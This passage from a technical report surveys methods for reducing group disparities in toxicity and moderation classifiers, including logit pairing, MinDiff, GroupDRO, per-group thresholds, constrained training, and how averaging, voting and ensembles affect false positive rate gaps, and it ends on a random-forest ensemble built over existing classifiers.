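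Here *J* is the ordinary loss for giving score *f*(*x*) to a comment with label *y*, *g* is the logit, and λ weights the penalty. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 have logits of 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty for that pair is 7.8λ. Because the penalty uses logits, it is larger for scores of 0.01 and 0.05 (1.65λ) than for 0.5 and 0.6 (0.41λ), although the second difference is much more likely to change a decision.

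Garg and colleagues compared this method with blindness and augmentation. They trained small neural networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested fairness on comments from another forum, where identity terms were more common. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out 12 others to see whether the benefit extended to terms not used in training. The score gap in the table is the token-fairness gap on harmless comments, averaged over ten training runs. The error-rate gaps are in percentage points, at a threshold of 0.5.

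| Method | Score gap, training terms | Score gap, held-out terms | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

Augmentation barely changed the score gap. Blindness and strong logit pairing almost eliminated it for the terms used in training, but no method reduced it much for held-out terms. Garg and colleagues correctly conclude that logit pairing generalizes to held-out terms better than blindness, but even its best result closed only about a sixth of the gap. "Christian" was a held-out term, so the blind classifier scored "Some people are Christian" at 0.16 and the same sentence about gay, straight, Jewish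 or Muslim people at 0.61.

The AUC on ordinary comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, but at a threshold of 0.5, the methods that shrank the score gap most also missed more toxic comments containing identity terms. With λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the unconstrained classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the unconstrained classifier had missed. Of those 83, 27 were toxic only because of the particular group they named, so a classifier that ignores which group a comment names has little chance of catching them.

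Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, but the score gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the penalty had made the lists for different identity terms nearly identical, so the classifier could no longer distinguish the terms in any comment. A modern language model represents the same word differently in different sentences, so it might be able to treat "gay" as harmless in one and insulting in another. These results are therefore mainly of historical interest, but a constraint on harmless text could still affect harmful text too.

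### Penalising differences between groups' scores

Logit pairing depends on word swaps, so it can't easily handle dialect. MinDiff, a method from Google, compares whole sets of scores instead. It needs to know which group a text belongs to for only part of the training data, and it doesn't need to know when the classifier is in use. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, define the loss as

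total loss = ordinary loss + λ × MMD(*S*₀, *S*₁),

where *S*₁ contains the scores of harmless texts about the group and *S*₀ the scores of other harmless texts. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how different two sets of numbers are:

MMD = average *k* within *S*₀ − 2 × average *k* between *S*₀ and *S*₁ + average *k* within *S*₁.

The function *k* gives the similarity of two scores. A common choice is *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−(*a* − *b*)² / *l*²), which is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for distant ones. Prost and colleagues set *l* to 0.1. If every harmless text about one group scores 0.10 and every harmless text about another scores 0.15, the MMD is 0.44. If the scores are 0.10 and 0.30, the MMD is 1.96, almost the maximum of 2.

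An earlier version of MinDiff penalised the correlation between score and group, which is zero whenever the two groups have the same average score. In the previous section's example, all the harmless texts about one group scored 0.3, while those about the other were split between 0 and 0.6. The correlation penalty is zero in this case, but the MMD is about 1.5, so training with the MMD penalty would continue to push the two sets of scores together.

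Prost and colleagues tested both penalties on a classifier that used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Without a penalty, the classifier was 84.5% accurate and the FPRs for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to less than one point and kept accuracy above 83%. The correlation penalty never reduced the gap below two points, and at its strongest it cut accuracy to about 65%.

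Prost and colleagues also tried the penalties on a production classifier that flags undesirable items. With the correlation penalty, the classifier was 5.22 times as likely to flag harmless items from the protected group as from the majority group. With the MMD penalty the ratio was 2.82, which is a substantial improvement but still far from equal treatment. Overall performance hardly changed in either case. They don't name the product. They also don't give the ratio without any penalty, so the total effect of MinDiff is unknown.

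Developers can adapt MinDiff to other measures. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) compares the scores of positive examples instead of negative ones. In content moderation, this would target gaps between groups in how often the classifier misses harmful text. For more than two groups, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses a version that compares each group's scores with the overall distribution. However, MinDiff failed in a test on AAE data.

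### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over classifiers: max*₉* (average loss on group *g*).

The groups usually combine an attribute with a label, so harmless texts about gay people would be one group and harmful texts about gay people another. The algorithm gives each group a weight and, at every step, multiplies it by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small number such as 0.01. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If one group's loss stays at 0.8 and another's at 0.2, the first group's weight will be about 20 times the second's after 500 steps.

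In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found that this can fail completely in large networks. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, words such as "never" appeared mostly in contradictions, much as "gay" appears mostly in toxic comments. The table shows the accuracy of the language model BERT on new sentences.

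| Training | Average, ordinary | Average, GroupDRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the model fits the data almost perfectly | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Stopped early | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A network that has memorised its training data has almost no training loss on any group, so GroupDRO has nothing to correct, and the errors appear only on new text. Stopping training early leaves some loss, which lets GroupDRO give more weight to the groups where the loss is highest. Any constraint that depends on training errors could have the same problem, so developers should check its effect on texts that the classifier hasn't seen.

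### Balanced batches and dialect

Developers who use GroupDRO usually also fill each small training batch with equal numbers of examples from every group, so that rare groups aren't left out. *Not Safe for All*, the 2026 audit of image-generator filters, included a retraining experiment that separated the effect of these balanced batches from that of the worst-group objective.

The researchers retrained the small language model behind NSFW-T, the filter that had over-flagged AAE and Chicano English. They varied the proportion of standard English in the training data while keeping its total size fixed. They defined 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties of English and two labels, and ran each set-up ten times. The FPR gap below is the average difference between a dialect and standard English, in percentage points. Figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

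| Standard English in the data | Training | Worst-group accuracy | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.17% ± 17.30 | 11.47 ± 7.35 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.58% ± 19.71 | 5.24 ± 6.80 |
| 99.5% | Balanced batches | 90.79% ± 16.61 | 3.00 ± 5.56 |
| 99.5% | Balanced batches and GroupDRO | 91.50% ± 17.23 | 2.93 ± 5.92 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.54% ± 0.99 | 0.12 ± 0.25 |
| 99% | Balanced batches | 99.65% ± 0.37 | 0.06 ± 0.15 |
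| 99% | Balanced batches and GroupDRO | 99.92% ± 0.17 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| One sixth | Ordinary | 99.95% ± 0.14 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

When 99.5% of the examples were in standard English, balanced batches reduced the FPR gap by 2.24 points, and the worst-group objective reduced it by another 0.07. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from showing the model the rare examples more often. But the results varied so much between runs that even the gain from balanced batches could be due to chance.

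Adding data had a much clearer effect. The training set held roughly 4,150 prompts, so 0.5% is about 20 prompts in dialect and 1% is about 40. Those 20 additional prompts helped far more than either change to the training method. Real dialect would probably require many more examples, because a single language model wrote all the dialect versions and may have repeated the same few markers. The task was also unusually easy. The harmless prompts were image captions the researchers had expanded with photographic keywords, while the harmful ones came from another collection, so the classifier may have separated them partly by style.

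### Separate thresholds for each group

A customer who can't retrain a classifier can still choose its threshold. Hardt and colleagues proposed setting a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a service's scores give these error rates on 1,000 harmless and 200 harmful texts about each group.

| Threshold | Group A: FPR | Group A: FNR | Group B: FPR | Group B: FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 20% | 12% | 10% |
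| 0.6 | 2% | 30% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 45% | 4% | 22% |

None of these thresholds gives both groups the same FPR. If the customer uses 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B, both FPRs are 4%. For group B, the number of harmless texts flagged falls from 120 to 40, but the number of harmful texts missed rises from 20 to 44. Both effects fall on group B, so its members might reasonably disagree about whether the change helps them.

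Equalised odds would also require equal FNRs, which are now 20% for group A and 22% for group B. Hardt and colleagues show that this may require some random decisions. The system picks two thresholds for a group, flags every text that scores above the higher one, and decides at random about texts that score between them. At an FPR of 4%, the system can't use the scores to catch more than 78% of the harmful texts about group B. Equalised odds, unlike equal FPRs alone, would therefore require it to catch only 78% for group A too, so it would miss four more harmful texts about group A without helping group B.

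The main practical drawback is that the system must know or guess the group for every message. If groups are defined by whom a text mentions, a list of identity terms may be enough, although it will miss some texts and others will mention several groups. Suppose the system recognises 80% of the texts about group B and applies the 0.5 threshold to the rest. If its mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the group's FPR will be 5.6% instead of 4%. People could also add a group's name to an abusive message to get the more lenient threshold. If groups are defined by who wrote the text, the platform would have to infer users' race from their profiles or dialect, which is much more intrusive.

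### The objection to treating groups differently

With separate thresholds, a classifier can treat two messages with the same score differently because of the group involved. Many people would call that discrimination. Hardt and colleagues support this objection with an example in which the chance that someone repays a loan depends only on their income, and incomes differ between two groups. A score based on income alone doesn't satisfy equalised odds. To satisfy it, the lender would have to treat people with the same income differently, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

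They reply that ignoring group membership doesn't make a system neutral, because other information often reveals it. They also argue that requiring equal error rates moves the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the company making the decisions, which gives the company a reason to collect better data. This incentive works better in lending than in moderation, because a lender loses money on bad loans, while users bear much of the harm from missed abuse.

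The strength of the objection depends on why the scores differ. If a classifier scores "Some people are gay" at 0.98 because of skewed training data, the same score already means different things for different groups, and a separate threshold partly corrects the error. If one group's FPR is higher only because it receives more abuse, as in the example of groups C and D, the scores may be equally reliable for both groups. The objection is much stronger in this case because a separate threshold would make the scores less equally reliable.

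### Adding a correction to the scores

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, propose a correction that works without a group label at the time of use. They leave the original classifier as it is and train a small additional model, *T*, whose output they add to the original logit:

corrected logit(*x*) = original logit(*x*) + *T*(*x*).

If the original score is 0.60 and *T* gives −1.5, the corrected score is 0.25. Training *T* involves minimising

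average difference between corrected and original outputs + λ × fairness penalty.

The fairness penalty can be MinDiff or almost any other penalty that developers use in training. The first part keeps the correction small and needs no labels, so developers can use plenty of ordinary text. For a family of simple models that includes logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that this approach gives the same result as retraining the whole classifier with the penalty. They don't prove this for neural networks, but their experiments gave similar results.

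The added correction is also faster. On the census data, trying a range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness took 11.7 minutes with the correction, including the time to train the original classifier, and 85.4 minutes with MinDiff. The correction had a larger advantage when only a few records had group labels, reducing the FPR gap by about as much as MinDiff while staying more accurate. MinDiff tended to overfit those few records and struggled to beat a crude method that gave some people the favourable outcome at random.

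All of these tests used tables of census, court, school and crime data. A linear formula was enough for *T* in those tests, but a correction for text would have to process language, so *T* would probably need to be a language model too. The method also still relies partly on guessing the group. Ţifrea and colleagues expected the correction to vary with people's gender, and it did. For a text classifier, *T* would have to respond to signs of the group in the text, even if no one recorded a guess.

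### Constrained training as a game

Penalties such as MinDiff require the developer to choose λ by trial and error. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, let the developer set a limit instead, for example that no group's FPR may differ from the overall FPR by more than one percentage point. Their algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier within the limits. They treat the search as a game over the quantity

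*L* = error + Σ λ*ₖ* × (disparity*ₖ* − limit*ₖ*),

where each λ*ₖ* is the price of breaking constraint *k*. One player chooses a classifier to make *L* small, and the other chooses the prices, up to a fixed total, to make *L* large. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm trains the classifier with the lowest total cost at the current prices.
2. It raises the price of every constraint that this classifier breaks and lowers the price of those it meets with room to spare.
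3. It checks the average of all the rounds so far, and stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

The penalties make some mistakes count more than others. The invented example from the first section has 2,000 texts, including 800 harmless ones about each group. Suppose the penalty for letting group B's FPR exceed the overall FPR is 0.4. Under Agarwal and colleagues' formula, flagging a harmless text about group B then counts as 1.5 mistakes instead of 1, and flagging one about group A counts as 0.5. Any training program that can weight mistakes differently can carry out the first step, whatever kind of classifier it produces.

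The method returns a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, because there may be no single classifier that meets the limits with an error rate as low as the mixture's.

| | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Classifier Q | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| P for a third of texts, Q for the rest | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% |

Neither P nor Q treats the groups equally, but the mixture does. The mixture is a kind of ensemble, although it uses one randomly chosen member for each text instead of combining the members' outputs.

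Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture comes close to the lowest possible error and approximately meets the limits on new data. The uncertainty is larger for small groups. With 100 harmless texts about a group and an FPR of 10%, chance would typically move the measured rate by about three points, so a limit of one point would mean little. The guarantee is also useless if the constraints contradict each other. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to classifiers with more than two labels and several kinds of constraint at once.

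In tests on census, court and law school records, the method usually matched or beat the alternatives, including separate thresholds, and removed most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The method doesn't require group membership as an input when the classifier is in use, but the classifiers in these tests had it, to make the comparison with separate thresholds fair. The tests therefore don't show how well the method works without it.

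Random decisions are awkward in moderation because the same message could stay up one day and come down the next. A user could repost it until it got through, and the decision would be hard to explain on appeal. The system also has to store every classifier in the mixture, which *FIFA* (2022) describes as less feasible for very large models. The alternative is to try a grid of penalty weights for the fairness constraints and keep the best single classifier. Agarwal and colleagues found that this worked about as well on new data with two groups, but with four groups and equalised odds the grid would have six dimensions, which they consider too much computation.

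Replacing the random choice with a vote in which each classifier's weight equals its share of the mixture can make the error rates unequal. In the example, Q has two thirds of the weight, so it would win every disagreement. The ensemble would then behave exactly like Q, with an FPR of 6% for group A and 2% for group B.

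## What combining classifiers does to group disparities

Weighted voting between P and Q failed because the result matched Q's output every time the two disagreed. Other ways of combining classifiers can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending largely on how often the classifiers make the same mistakes.

### Averaging scores

Suppose three classifiers score a harmless sentence about gay people and the same sentence about straight people.

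| | "gay" | "straight" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The gap in the averaged score always equals the average of the individual classifiers' gaps. Here, all three classifiers share a gap of 0.20, and their individual gaps differ from it by +0.20, 0 and −0.20. Averaging cancels these differences and leaves the shared 0.20. With more classifiers, random differences would cancel more reliably, but the shared bias would remain.

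Existing services share some of their bias. The five that Hartmann and colleagues tested gave "Being Muslim is fun" an average score 0.06 higher than "Being Christian is fun", and an ensemble that averaged their scores would have kept that gap.

False positive rates don't follow the same rule, because the ensemble averages the classifiers' scores before applying its threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, classifier 1 flags the sentence about gay people but the ensemble doesn't. At 0.25, the ensemble flags it, although classifier 3 alone would not.

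A trained combiner can do better than a plain average because it can weight its inputs unequally. It could give no weight to classifiers 1 and 2 and use classifier 3, or it could use one biased score to offset another. With only the first two classifiers, the formula 2 × (score 2) − (score 1) gives both sentences 0.10, so the gap disappears. A harmful text that scores 0.9 on both classifiers still gets 0.9. But if an abusive text scores 0.9 on classifier 1 and 0.5 on classifier 2, the formula gives it 0.1, whereas an average gives it 0.7.

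The combiner learns its weights from labelled examples, so it can correct a bias only if those examples reveal it. Sturman and colleagues therefore also reweighted their ensemble's training data.

### Voting

Some systems combine decisions instead of scores. Suppose three filters each have an FPR of 2% for group A and 4% for group B, and each misses 20% of the harmful texts about either group. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one filter doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong about the same text.

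If each of the three filters has an FPR of *p*, the chance that at least one flags a harmless text is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. The chance that at least two flag it is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and the chance that all three do is *p*³.

| Rule for flagging | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Gap in points | Ratio | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 2% | 4% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Any of the three | 5.9% | 11.5% | 5.6 | 1.96 | 0.8% |
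| Majority | 0.12% | 0.47% | 0.35 | 3.9 | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 0.0064% | 0.006 | 8.0 | 48.8% |

Majority voting shrinks the gap between the two groups' false positive rates by more than four fifths but nearly doubles their ratio. When a single filter's false positive rate *p* is small, the majority's rate is close to 3*p*², so doubling *p* roughly quadruples it. Flagging a text if any filter flags it nearly triples the gap and slightly reduces the ratio. Out of 100,000 harmless texts about group B, majority voting would flag about 470, compared with 4,000 for a single filter, so most people in group B would probably prefer majority voting despite its higher ratio.

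Majority voting helps only when each filter is right more often than wrong, because it lowers error rates below 50% and raises those above 50%. If three independent filters each had an FPR of 40% for group A and 60% for group B, a majority vote would have FPRs of 35% and 65%, and the gap would grow from 20 points to 30. Google's service had such a high FPR on harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish people that a majority vote of three independent filters with the same rate would flag about 98% of those texts.

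### When classifiers make the same mistakes

Real filters often learn from similar data, so their mistakes are rarely independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, uses a simple model of correlated votes. In moderation terms, each text has its own probability of being flagged, and each filter independently flags the text with that probability. The correlation between the filters' decisions ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table applies this model to the invented filters and lists the FPR for group A before the FPR for group B.

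| Rule for flagging | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 5.9% / 11.5% | 3.6% / 7.2% | 2% / 4% |
| Majority | 0.12% / 0.47% | 1.7% / 3.4% | 2% / 4% |

With a correlation of 0.5, majority voting loses most of its benefit, and the ratio between the groups falls back to about 2. The trading signals had a correlation of 0.96, so three votes were equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones. A majority of three was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the signals had been independent.

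Adding members doesn't solve this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of *N* voters who are right as

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*] × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ],

where *p* is now each voter's chance of being right and ρ is the average correlation between voters. At a correlation of 0.5, ten voters still have 55% of a single voter's variance, and no number of voters can bring it below 50%.

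Language models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On the questions they got wrong, the models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, but giving weak models the same vote as the best one probably contributed too. A trained combiner could at least learn to give more weight to the more accurate models.

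The correlation between filters' mistakes can also differ between groups. Suppose the name of group B makes all three filters flag the same 4% of harmless texts, while their mistakes about group A remain independent. The majority's FPR is then 0.12% for group A and 4% for group B. The gap grows from 2 to 3.9 percentage points and the ratio from 2 to 34, so majority voting is less fair than a single filter by both measures. Something similar could easily happen with identity terms, since words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the harm score in every service that Hartmann and colleagues tested.

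### Fair parts and unfair systems

These problems can arise even when each filter is fair before it is combined with others. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows this with an example in which everyone in one group has a 75% chance of a positive decision. In the other group, half the members have a 50% chance and half are certain to get one, so the average is also 75%. If everyone gets two independent decisions and needs only one to be positive, the rates become 93.75% and 87.5%, because a second decision makes no difference to people who were already certain of a positive one.

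If a moderation system flags a text whenever any of its filters flags it, two groups can have equal false positive rates on every filter but unequal rates overall. When the filters' mistakes about one group fall on the same texts more often than their mistakes about the other, a smaller share of the first group's harmless texts is wrongly flagged.

Dwork and Ilvento mainly study individual fairness, which requires that similar cases have similar chances of a positive decision. They prove that for any non-trivial measure of similarity, classifiers can each meet this standard while their combination breaks it. If the standard allowed a difference of two percentage points, each of the invented filters would meet it, but flagging text whenever any filter flags it would produce a difference of 5.6 points. Dwork and Ilvento also identify conditions under which adding a classifier is safe, but these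 require everyone to have at least a 50% chance of a positive decision, so a moderation system that met them would be useless because it would flag at least half of all harmless text.

Individually unfair classifiers can also combine into a fair system. If one filter has FPRs of 2% for group A and 4% for group B, and an independent filter has the reverse, flagging text when either filter does gives both groups an FPR of 5.9%. Dwork and Ilvento therefore conclude that testing each classifier separately can't establish whether the whole system is fair.

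The ratios follow a more regular pattern. Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, proves that when one positive decision from any of several independent classifiers is enough, the ratio between two people's chances of a positive outcome can't exceed the largest ratio for any single classifier. When all the classifiers must agree, the ratios can multiply. The invented filters match this result, since their ratio of 2 became 1.96 when one objection was enough and 8 when all three had to agree. Mossé argues that ratios are the better measure because, when probabilities are small, almost any difference in percentage points looks acceptable. That is a good reason to report the ratio, but a developer who looked only at ratios would prefer the rule that wrongly flags 11.5% of group B's texts to the one that wrongly flags 0.47%.

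### Training the parts for the whole

In *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification*, Atwood, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to improve fairness in practice for systems that hide a comment if any of several classifiers flags it. They extended MinDiff, which penalizes differences between groups' scores, to these systems.

The obvious approach is to add a penalty for every pair of classifier and group. With 100 classifiers and four groups, each training step would need 400 sets of examples. Atwood and colleagues made two changes:

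- They compared only texts that were harmless by every rule. Ordinary MinDiff would treat a threat as a harmless example for the insult classifier, although the whole system should flag it.
- They penalised differences for one randomly chosen group at each step, so the amount of extra data no longer grew with the number of groups.

Atwood and colleagues prove that the first change gives the whole system equal FPRs across groups if each classifier has the same FPR for every group and no two classifiers flag the same text. The system's FPR is then the sum of the classifiers' FPRs. For example, rates of 1%, 2% and 3% would add up to 6% for every group. Real comments are often both toxic and insulting, so the proof rarely applies exactly, as they acknowledge.

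The experiment on Civil Comments is the most relevant here because it used text. The researchers trained separate classifiers for toxicity, insults and identity attacks, then measured the combined system's gaps in false positive rate (FPR) for comments about Black, gay or lesbian, female and transgender people. For all four groups, applying a fairness penalty to each classifier gave a higher AUC at a given FPR gap than applying it to a single classifier trained to make the overall decision. Making the individual classifiers fairer therefore helped in practice, although it doesn't guarantee a fairer system. The network was very small and ignored word order, so a modern guard model might behave differently.

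Atwood and colleagues also tested the method on a real product's policy filter, which consists of many classifiers. Ordinary MinDiff was too slow to run. With both changes, the ratio of a minority group's FPR to the baseline population's fell by 35% for one group and 17% for another. Training speed fell by 14%, and the average score for detecting violations fell by 4%. They don't give the original ratios, so readers can't tell how unequal the rates remained.

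### Ordinary ensembles on tables and images

Most experiments on ensembles and fairness have used tabular data or images. These experiments can show how ensembling affects groups, but the size of the effects may not carry over to text.

In *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles* (2023), Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues combined four types of ensemble with eight bias mitigators, which are methods for making a classifier fairer. They used 13 tables of data on subjects such as credit, criminal records and medical spending, with between 118 and 48,842 rows. *Bagging* trains copies of a model on random samples of the data, and *boosting* trains them in sequence, each to correct earlier mistakes. *Voting* combines different kinds of model, and *stacking* trains a final model on the other models' outputs, like the trained combiner described above.

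The researchers measured fairness with the disparate impact ratio and repeated each test on different splits of the data. They then rescaled the results within each dataset from 0 to 1 and averaged them. In the table, higher fairness is better, and lower volatility means fairness varied less between splits.

| Ensemble | Fairness, no mitigator | Volatility, no mitigator | Fairness, mitigator in training | Volatility, mitigator in training |
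|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Bagging | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Boosting | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Voting | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Stacking | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Without a mitigator, every ensemble was slightly less fair than a single model. Bagging and voting made the results much steadier, which is useful because a classifier that looks fair on one sample may look unfair on the next. Mitigators improved fairness far more than ensembling did. Voting and stacking did poorly with mitigators, perhaps partly because these ensembles combined four different mitigators, while the others used the one that had worked best on each dataset.

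Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, studied the same four types of ensemble without mitigators. They also found that an ensemble's fairness depends on its members, and suggested choosing the members and settings with fairness in mind.

Research on images has produced more optimistic claims. Ko and colleagues (2023) reported in *FAIR-Ensemble* that fairness "naturally emerges" when the predictions of several copies of a neural network, trained from different random starting points, are combined. But the groups they compared were the types of image that the network recognised best and worst, not groups of people.

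In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on men and women. They trained 20 copies of a network and measured accuracy as the ensemble grew. In a simulation where the training data had few men and many wrong labels for women, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 78.3% and the accuracy gap between the sexes fell from 1.9 points to almost zero. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men, whose accuracy was lower, and by 0.7 points for women.

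They conclude that ensembling helps both groups and narrows the gap, but their chest X-ray results are more mixed. Women started with lower accuracy and gained so much that they overtook men. The gap was smallest with three networks and grew again with more. Groups with equal accuracy could also have different FPRs, as in the first section's invented example.

Their results on training data may be more useful to people who build text classifiers. For the hair task, training on a set with 80% men gave a gap 3.4 points smaller than training on an evenly balanced set, and slightly higher overall accuracy. If harmless text about one group is harder to recognise, a text classifier may similarly need more examples of it than of harmless text about other groups.

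Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* that ensembles can also make classifiers less fair. They trained 1,000 networks and compared ensembles of ten with their average member on 15 combinations of task and group, using chest X-rays and photographs of faces. The ensembles always performed better overall. In estimating whether a person was over 40, they were 2.2 points more accurate, but the gap between men and women in the true positive rate was 1.7 points larger. The paper's figures imply that the gap in the false positive rate grew by about the same amount. Some gaps shrank slightly in other tasks, but the largest changes were increases.

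They trace this to how much the members disagree about each group. If ten networks give identical answers, combining them changes nothing, so a group gains only where the members differ. They tested this on examples that each contained two pictures of clothing. The pictures were identical for one group and showed different items of the same type for the other. Networks could therefore rely on different pictures only in the second group, and ensembling helped only that group. When they varied how much information the second picture added, more disagreement led to larger differences between the groups.

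This mechanism should apply to text too, since it follows from how voting works. If the members of a text ensemble all treat "gay" as a sign of abuse but make scattered mistakes on other harmless comments, the ensemble will correct the scattered mistakes and keep flagging comments about gay people.

Schweighofer and colleagues corrected the extra unfairness with separate thresholds for each group. In the age task, this brought the ensemble's gap back to that of an average member without reducing accuracy. They also tried weighting the members unequally, based on either validation results or each member's unfairness, but this worked less well. On average, both methods gave results between those of the ordinary ensemble and a single network, with a lot of variation.

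### Constraining every member

A developer can apply a fairness constraint to each member of an ensemble instead of correcting the finished ensemble. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) did this in *OxEnsemble* for medical images, where some groups had very few examples. They trained 21 classifiers on top of one shared image network, holding out a different part of the data for each. They then adjusted each classifier on its held-out part, for example so that it detected at least 70% of the disease cases in every group. The final decision was a majority vote.

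If every member of an ensemble meets a minimum detection rate in every group, the majority vote provably meets it too, as long as the ensemble is "competent" for each group. In a competent ensemble, the majority is right at least as often as it is wrong, both when the vote is nearly even and when the margin is wider. If the members' mistakes are independent, a detection rate above 50% in every group is enough. If their mistakes are correlated, the minimum may have to be higher.

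A similar argument applies to harmless cases. If every member of an ensemble had an FPR of at most 5% for every group, and the ensemble was competent on harmless text about each group, the ensemble's FPR would also be at most 5% for every group. Equal FPRs are harder to guarantee, because voting can lower one group's FPR more than another's. With the invented filters, majority voting kept both FPRs well below 4% but raised the ratio between them from 2 to 3.9.

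The constraints made a large difference on the hardest dataset, photographs of skin conditions, which had only 60 positive cases in the smallest group. Rystrøm and colleagues averaged the best accuracy each method could reach as they raised the required detection rate from 50% to 100%. Their ensemble scored 67.7%, an ordinary ensemble 57.0% and a single network 51.3%. The ordinary ensemble had the same design without the constraints, so most of the gain over the single network came from them. On images of skin cancer, the scores were much closer, at 71.1%, 69.8% and 65.7%.

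Separate thresholds for each group worked badly when Rystrøm and colleagues tested them on detecting glaucoma, an eye disease. An ordinary ensemble with group thresholds still had a gap of more than 11 points in detection rates, while the constrained ensemble's gap stayed below 5. Group thresholds require more data for each group than the researchers had, and the images had no group labels. Their own method handles missing labels by training each model in the ensemble to predict the group as well as the disease. A text version would have to guess whom a comment mentions or which dialect its author uses, which raises the same privacy problem as group thresholds.

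Small samples also mean that a constraint met on held-out data may fail on new data, so Rystrøm and colleagues give a formula for how much stricter the held-out target should be. Applied to false positives, the formula suggests that a developer who wants to be 95% sure of measuring an FPR below 5% on 1,000 new harmless texts about a group should aim for about 3.4% on 1,000 held-out ones. With 100 texts in each set, even an FPR of zero on the held-out texts would not be enough.

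## A small ensemble trained over existing classifiers with reweighted data

Rystrøm and colleagues could adjust every member of their ensemble, but a company that buys harm scores from outside providers has no access to the models behind them. Sturman and colleagues at Google designed their ensemble for this situation. They left three existing classifiers unchanged and trained a small model on their outputs. They then measured which subgroups the small model treated worst, gave those subgroups more weight in the training data, and retrained the model.

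### From 34 scores to four

One of the three source classifiers is Detoxify, an open model from Unitary that scores text for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. The other two are internal, proprietary classifiers that the paper doesn't name. Their outputs include scores for abuse, conflict and sensitive topics. Together, the three produce 34 scores for each text, and the ensemble converts these into four: hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence.

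The four scores follow a policy the team wrote for the study. The source classifiers were not built for that policy, so the ensemble had to learn from labelled examples which combinations of the 34 scores matched it. A company whose rules differ from its provider's could do the same with a small set of texts labelled under its own rules. This works only if the scores contain relevant information. For instance, scores for insults and threats would do little to help detect fraud.

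The ensemble is a random forest, a set of decision trees that are each trained on a random sample of the data. Each tree applies a series of tests to a text, such as whether its identity attack score is above 0.2, until the text reaches an end point called a leaf. The tree's score for the text is the share of training texts in that leaf that are harmful. The forest averages the scores of its trees.

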